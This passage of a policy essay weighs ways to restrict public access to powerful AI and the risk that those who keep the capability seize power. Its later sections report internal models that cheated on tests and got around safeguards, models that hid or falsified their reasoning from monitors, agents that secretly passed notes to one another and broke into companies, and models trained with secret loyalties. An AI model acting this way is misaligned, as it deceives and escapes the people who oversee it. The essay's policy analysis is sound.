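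Governments and developers have four main options besides testing. The table compares all five by whom they would affect.

| Option | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses | Does it reach foreign developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Developers under the testing country's laws | People who alter or improve a model after it passes | Only if they want to do business there |
| Staged release | Developers willing to wait | Developers in a hurry to win users | Only if they choose it |
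| Chip controls | Anyone training a very large model | People running models that already exist | Yes, but smuggling and better training methods weaken them |
| Limits on distillation | Developers who copy closed models | Developers who train independently or copy open models | Partly, through their access to closed models |
| International agreement | Developers in countries that join | Countries that stay out, and secret projects | Yes, if their governments take part |

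**Staged release** means offering a model first as a hosted service, watching how people misuse it, and publishing the weights only if the problems look manageable. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, which left a short time to watch for misuse, whatever the company's reason for the gap. Özcan and colleagues would make each step towards openness depend on evidence of safety. A hosted trial can't reveal everything, because careful attackers may wait for the weights. Another version of staged release keeps part of the model on the developer's servers and publishes the rest, so that nobody can run the whole model without the developer. Casper notes that researchers still have to make this secure and efficient.

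**Chip controls** work because training a model takes far more hardware than running it. Barnett estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, but only a few to run. A handful of factories make nearly all of these chips, so governments can track new ones fairly easily. Barnett proposes moving large groups of chips into monitored data centres while this is still possible. Chip controls can do more than the other options to slow a foreign developer that doesn't cooperate.

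Smugglers also evade chip restrictions. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, or half the lower figure in Barnett's estimate. Improved training methods are a greater threat to the restrictions in the long run. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training a dangerous model takes 30,000 chips today, training an equally capable one would take about 1,100 chips after three years at the slow rate. At the fast rate, it would take 500 after one year and about 8 after two.

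Controlling chips is a much weaker way to restrict models that already exist. If a few chips are enough to run a dangerous model, governments would have to watch even small groups of them, which Barnett thinks may be too difficult. Gomes suggests building chips that can prove what they are running and limit unapproved work. This could allow models to be released widely with some supervision, but older chips wouldn't have this feature, and people would have good reason to worry about their privacy.

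**Limits on distillation** restrict training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, one. Amodei says distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch, so it lets Chinese companies partly evade the chip controls and come within a few months of American models. The open letter defends distillation as a standard technique and calls for the law to address only unlawful copying. A provider can ban accounts that collect answers on a huge scale, but this gets harder if a company spreads its requests over many customers, and the provider can't take back answers that have already been saved. Limits on distillation would therefore delay other developers from catching up but not prevent it.

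**International agreement** is the only option that could put the leading Chinese and American developers under the same rules with their governments' support. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and that the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree. He thinks the party might agree in the case of biological weapons. An agreement limited to testing models for help with pandemics would ask less of governments than Barnett's plan, which forbids very large training runs and lets countries check each other's data centres. Few countries will readily let a rival inspect a military site. The record so far isn't encouraging either. Özcan and colleagues note that the declaration from the Paris summit in February 2025 endorsed open-source AI without addressing the risks of the most advanced models, and that the United States and Britain still did not sign it.

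These measures reinforce each other. Chip controls and limits on distillation can give governments more time to negotiate, and an agreement would reduce the incentive to avoid national tests. None of them can recover a model that people have already downloaded.

### Can restriction make people less safe?

Gomes argues that restricting models without offering a supervised alternative may increase the danger. People who lose access will use unofficial channels, foreign services or smuggled hardware, where nobody can see what they are doing. As evidence, he cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69 per cent of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organisations had prohibited.

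The survey shows that people get around bans, but most of those employees presumably wanted to finish their work faster, so it is weak evidence about attackers. The argument also depends on which kind of model people use. A ban can't make someone who already runs an open-weight model at home less visible, because no provider was watching them before. If they use a closed model, though, their provider may lose the chance to catch them.

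Suppose 100 people are using a closed model to prepare attacks, and the provider would catch 30 of them. A new rule cuts off all 100. If 40 give up and 60 switch to an equally good open model, 60 attackers go uncaught instead of 70, so the rule has helped. If only 20 give up, 80 go uncaught, and the rule has made things worse. Restriction backfires in this example when fewer people give up than the provider would have caught. Backfiring is less likely if the open model is weaker, since some of those who switch will fail, but this advantage shrinks as open models get closer to closed ones in capability.

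Strict rules can push honest users away too. Hugging Face's investigators switched to an open-weight model because closed ones refused to help them. Many countries also have reason to use open-weight models because they lack local cloud computing for AI. Gomes cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud data centres and that only 30 of these offer specialised AI chips. Elsewhere, people who can't rely on a foreign service can often run a small open-weight model on an ordinary server.

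Even rich countries have started to worry about losing access. According to Kahn, the *Financial Times* reported in August that the British government was assessing, partly because of the June order against Fable 5, what would happen if American companies cut the country off. Britain has also set up a £500 million fund for its own AI. A government that expects to lose access to American models has good reason to build its own or adopt open ones, and American providers can't monitor either kind.

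## Can those who keep the capability be trusted more than the public?

If public access to powerful AI is restricted, some people will still have the weights and the power to decide who may use them. The fifth premise of the argument for restriction is that restriction would prevent more harm than it causes, including any harm that comes from leaving them with that power.

If millions of people hold the capability, some of them may use it to kill on a large scale. If only a few hold it, they may be able to dominate everyone else. Suppose a restriction lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by a and raises the yearly chance that a small group seizes lasting power by d. If an attack would do harm A and a seizure of power would do harm D, the restriction is worth having only if

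a × A > d × D.

If a seizure of power were ten times as bad as an attack, a restriction that cut the chance of an attack by 1 percentage point would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a seizure by less than 0.1 points. Nobody can measure these quantities, but there is reason to think a seizure would do great harm, because societies usually recover from plagues and wars, while AI might help a dictatorship last indefinitely.

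### OpenAI's case for spreading AI widely

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit that promised to encourage its researchers to publish their work. The current version of its founding statement (OpenAI, 2015) calls for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Copies from the week of the launch, in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), have "as is possible safely" instead of "as possible". The founders seem to have accepted some limit on distribution from the start, though they didn't say where it was.

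The journalist Steven Levy asked the co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, whether their work might empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most people are good and together restrain the bad ones, and that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He was more afraid of a single AI far more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

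Wide access to AI can protect people only if most users mean well and their AIs can stop the harm that other people's AIs do. The second condition is the doubtful one, because even though well-meaning users can repair software, they can't recall a biological virus that is already spreading.

### Scott Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander answered within a week in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined a group in the 1920s who feared that one nation would monopolise the atomic bomb. They invented a bomb that anyone could build from Model T engine parts and posted the instructions to every household. Any mistake in building it would set it off and destroy a hemisphere.

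In this story people die by accident, and Alexander was much less worried about malice. He described a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI for years before switching it on, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the testing. If Dr. Good publishes everything he learns, Dr. Amoral can download it and finish first, so openness lets the least careful developer determine how soon the AI is switched on.

The argument assumes that AI will go from crude to superhuman too quickly for anyone to react (a "hard takeoff") and that a superhuman AI will be very hard to control. If both assumptions are true, it hardly matters who owns the AI, and Alexander wrote that he would be relieved to learn that even Dr. Evil could control one. He accepted that OpenAI's approach makes sense if progress is slow and control is easy.

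*A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* challenged the first premise. It argued that an AI has to interact with the world to gain knowledge, which takes time, and that early human-level systems would use so many resources that governments could find any built in secret.

Progress since then has been more gradual than Alexander feared. His example of a hard takeoff was an AI that goes from being as clever as a cow to proving the Riemann hypothesis within a month. An AI did prove it in November 2026, but only after years of steadily better models from several competing companies. This supports OpenAI's original view, though a hard takeoff could still happen if AI begins to do most AI research.

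Alexander also thought that people exaggerated the danger of monopoly. Apple and Google overtook Microsoft, governments can break up a company that gets too strong, and the United States mostly didn't press its advantage when it alone had nuclear weapons. These are good reasons not to panic about a dominant company, but they are less reassuring when the government itself holds the AI or shares an interest with the company that does.

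Alexander's essay soon reached OpenAI's leaders. Ilya Sutskever, the company's research director, accepted in an email quoted by Willison (2024) that sharing everything could help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe AI. He wrote that it would make sense to become less open as the technology got closer to being built, and that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI but need not see the science. He still considered sharing everything the right strategy in the short term, "for recruitment purposes".

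### Jeremy Howard's case against licensing

By 2023 some researchers were proposing that governments license the developers of the most capable models. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argued against this in his essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*.

Howard argues that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe while building it, any more than a manufacturer can make a pen that writes only harmless letters. The harm depends on the use, so governments should regulate uses. He argues that a licensing rule would leave the full models with a few large companies, and that people who can train and alter a model have much more power than customers who can only send it requests. The more valuable the models become, the harder other powerful people will try to get them, by law or by theft. If AI is as powerful as the supporters of licensing believe,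 their rule would create a dangerous imbalance of power. Howard prefers to trust society at large, as reformers did when they extended education and the vote.

His point about imbalance is hard to answer, because it gets stronger as AI gets more dangerous. His warning about theft also looks reasonable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that security experts at the major laboratories assume the Chinese Communist Party has probably already got into their systems. But the comparison with voting and education is weak, because the majority can outvote a bad voter but has no similar check on one person with a pandemic virus. Regulating uses also works best when the authorities can punish an offender afterwards, which is too late for an attack that kills millions.

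### How a few people could seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described the opposite danger in more detail in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Taking over a country has always required many people, such as soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to run the state, and they can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners tried to seize power in the Soviet Union, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, plotters would need far fewer people to agree.

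Davidson and his colleagues identify three conditions that would make such a coup easier:

- **Loyalty to one leader.** A president or chief executive replaces staff with AI systems that follow that person's orders even when they are illegal.
- **Secret loyalties.** Someone with access to the training process makes a model that appears to serve its users but will help its secret master when the chance comes. It could pass this loyalty on to later models that it helps to build.
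- **Exclusive access.** A small group can use far better AI for strategy, hacking or weapons design than anyone who might oppose it.

A ban on public access would contribute most directly to the last of these. It would change little if rival companies, universities, courts and opposition parties kept the capability, but a great deal if only one company and one government agency did. A ban could also make secret loyalties harder to find, because fewer outsiders could test the model.

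Nobody has carried out a coup like this, and AI could not replace an army in December 2026. This argument and the argument that individuals will use AI to make pandemic viruses are both predictions about more capable systems. Kokotajlo adds that power could become concentrated even without a plot. If up to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest models, about ten minds would make almost every important decision.

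Amodei also fears a seizure of power more than destruction by individuals. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might attempt it, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and AI companies, including his own. He worries about democracies for a reason similar to Davidson's. The usual safeguards rely on people refusing to turn the army or the intelligence services against the public, and AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around those safeguards. He fears that one person or a handful could run a drone army, leaving too few "fingers on the button".

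Even if several competing powers balanced each other, as some people hope, Amodei argues that each could still repress its own population, who would have no powerful AI to defend themselves with. This seems to support giving the public powerful AI, although he doesn't draw that conclusion. He would arm democracies with AI, outlaw its use for mass surveillance and propaganda at home, and watch AI companies closely.

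Public access would probably be a weak defence against a government, much as rifles are against an army. A person with a rented server can run a few copies of a model, while a government could run millions. A subscription to a closed model is weaker still, because the provider or the state can end it, as happened with Fable 5. Open-weight models don't have this problem, but an opposition party, a newspaper or a smaller country with its own data centre could do far more with one than a citizen at home. Dividing power therefore depends more on how many independent institutions have good models than on how many individuals do.

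*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues that state control of AGI would leave fewer projects in which somebody could misuse the technology or release it recklessly, and that governments are usually more patient than companies. But state control could also put great power in dangerous hands and make a race between countries more hostile.

A company can refuse to help the state, but this is not a dependable check. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, Anthropic would not let the US government use its AI for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons beyond human control, but other companies, notably OpenAI, quickly stepped in. Companies and the state also sometimes cooperate. Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the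 National Security Agency to conduct offensive hacking operations.

### Models that nobody outside may ever use

Developers already use their best models for some time before the public gets them. Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm*, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful models. The sources said the models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Training rewards a model for passing tests, so a more capable model gets better at cheating, sometimes by getting around its safeguards. Some of the most advanced models also hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

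Some of the employees think researchers can solve these problems, and others want to stop training new models. Another option under discussion is to keep the best models inside the companies and sell products that draw on them, for example in science or business software.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, came from an internal OpenAI test. When a model stays internal, it is also true that only its owner knows what it can do.

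Amodei proposed a partial remedy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an outline for legislation that includes a speed limit on AI that improves AI. The podcaster Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, describes the limit as a required wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company can use a new model to help develop a more capable one. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait for its own models, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

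Under Patel's proposed rule, no company could use a model to build its successor until the public had had access to it for at least 90 days. The company could take as long as it needed to add safeguards before releasing the model, and the public version could refuse to help with advanced AI research. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, so the rule would have prevented it from using the underlying model, Mythos 5, to build a successor before 7 September.

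Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to grow without such a rule. When progress speeds up, a delay of the same length means a bigger difference in ability. Preparing a release also takes work that doesn't advance a company's own research, so a company racing to build superintelligence may decide that customers are a distraction. Each release might also provoke the public or the government, especially once AI starts to replace whole jobs.

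Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, had suggested a similar rule a week earlier and tried to measure the gap at Anthropic. From late February to late September 2026, the best model that most employees could use was about 5 points ahead of the best public one on an index of ability. This shows that the gap is real, but we can't tell from a difference in index points how much more dangerous the internal model was.

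### If a model is unsafe for the public, is it unsafe for research?

Patel bases his rule on the claim that a company that can't trust a model with the public should certainly not trust it to build the next model. He compares withholding a model from the public while letting it build its successor to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with a baby. He also argues that the problems a company must solve before a public release are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build its successor. For instance, monitors that can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon could hardly catch rogue agents tampering with training data. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, summarises the principle as taking the lower-stakes risk before the higher-stakes one.

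A company can watch a few thousand employees more closely than a billion users. Suppose a model's safeguards fail once in every 100,000 malicious attempts. If the public makes 10 million such attempts a year, about 100 will succeed, whereas if the staff make ten, the chance that any succeed is about 1 in 10,000. A model can therefore be too dangerous for the public and reasonably safe for a vetted staff, as long as the danger comes from the people using it. Societies accept this reasoning for smallpox. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, keep the last official stocks of the virus, and they are not expected to offer it to the public first.

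The reply is much weaker when the danger comes from the model itself. An untrustworthy model can do harm without a malicious user, and inside the company it may run as thousands of agents with access to the code and data used to build its successor. Watching the staff doesn't help much if the agents are doing the work.

Companies have not always watched their agents closely either. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI, who said that internal models often hadn't gone through much safety testing and that companies hadn't deployed internal safeguards. OpenAI's agents had been passing notes to one another for months before the Hugging Face break-in, and the company's monitoring failed to flag what they were doing during the test itself. When Anthropic's models hacked three companies during tests, they were running without the monitoring and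 classifiers that Anthropic uses on public versions.

So Patel is wrong about misuse but largely right about loss of control. His subset argument oversimplifies, because a company could be bad at stopping jailbreaks and still be good at containing its agents. However, the evidence from 2026 gives little reason to assume that any company is good at containing them.

His proposed remedy is less convincing than his account of the problem. If the public version refuses to do AI research, 90 days of public use won't reveal much about how the model behaves when it does that research. The 90 days start at release, so a company in a hurry would have a reason to release a model before its safeguards were ready. Attackers would also get stronger models sooner, and competitors could train their own models on the released models' answers.

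Independent testers could instead have the complete internal model for the same 90 days. They would see the behaviour that matters most, and a billion strangers would not get a chance to misuse the model. But the public would learn less about how fast AI was advancing, and Patel considers alerting the public and governments one of the main benefits of his rule.

### Whose interests do the arguments serve?

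Critics of restriction often say that companies exaggerate the danger of AI to keep out competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, because they would make every company adopt practices that Anthropic already has. Karpf also points out that Amodei's worries did not delay Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that sceptics see the warnings as business strategy. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) blames the fear of superintelligence for decisions that make AI less transparent and more consolidated.

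Some of Amodei's positions don't fit this charge well. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says any federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed. He also says that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued for carelessness. A company that only wanted convenient rules would prefer one weak national standard and immunity from lawsuits.

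Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. This looks like a sacrifice, though Parekh reports that the company's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay and the 14-day wait. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but a reputation for caution can be worth money.

Advocates of openness, including Sutskever and many signatories of the July 2026 letter, have interests too. Sutskever saw sharing as a way to recruit. A developer that is behind can gain by giving its model away, since this lowers the price its competitors can charge.

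Motives are a poor guide to whether an argument is valid. The truth of Amodei's claim that a virus spreads faster than a vaccine can be developed doesn't depend on whether he owns shares. Interests matter more when a company reports something only it can check, such as how dangerous its unreleased model is or how well its monitoring works. Lawfare quotes Anthropic as justifying its existence partly by saying that it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier. Outsiders can't judge that claim without seeing how the company behaves in private.

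### Checks on those who keep the capability

A restriction would be easier to accept if the people who kept the capability had to answer to someone else. Five kinds of check could accompany the restriction, and most weapons regimes have at least some of them.

**Outside audit.** Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside each leading company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun doing this voluntarily, and he notes that a White House accord recommended similar steps for the industry. He models the idea on banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Karpf answers that bank supervision works because the law requires it and regulators can impose large fines. He adds that a company can send away evaluators it invited, and that evaluators who earn a fifth of what its engineers earn will eventually apply for a job there. He compares them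 to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

A law could give evaluators independent pay and a right of entry, but they would still need a way to measure risk. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for finding out whether an advanced AI would try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standard claims an auditor could confirm or refute. An auditor can establish that a company followed its procedures, but can't yet show that those procedures are good enough.

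People whom a provider turns away need to be able to appeal to someone outside the provider who can look at the evidence and reverse the decision. Companies need the same protection against governments, as the June order against Anthropic showed.

A company could tell the public that an internal model exists, roughly what it can do and what the company uses it for, without releasing the model or any dangerous details. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases. Most existing rules and customs developed around releases, so a company that stopped releasing its best models could escape much scrutiny.

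**Public oversight.** Legislators can set the conditions for access, and courts can hear complaints. Lawsuits also help, because a court can make a company hand over documents it would rather keep secret. Karpf cites Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

No single person should be able to direct a very large number of AI agents in secret. Amodei suggests that companies publicly promise not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to build or stockpile military hardware. Davidson and his colleagues also want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever orders it, and outsiders to check the models for secret loyalties. Several organisations could share access to the strongest capabilities, so that none could use them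 against the others.

The table compares these checks in weapons regimes with the position of AI in the United States at the end of 2026.

| Check | Example from weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | International inspectors visit declared nuclear sites | Some companies invite evaluators and set the terms |
| Appeal | A laboratory that loses permission to handle dangerous pathogens can appeal | OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a refusal |
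| Disclosure | The pathogen programme publishes yearly counts of inspections, losses and releases | Companies choose much of what they reveal about internal models |
| Public oversight | Congress set the rules on machine guns, and courts have reviewed how officials apply them | Officials stopped Fable 5 by letter, without published conditions |
| Divided control | Two officers must act together to launch a land-based nuclear missile | No general law stops one executive from directing a company's agents |

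Even the controls on nuclear and biological weapons have gaps. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, although other people have to carry it out. The treaty against biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years after signing it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outside scientists could not investigate there until the 1990s.
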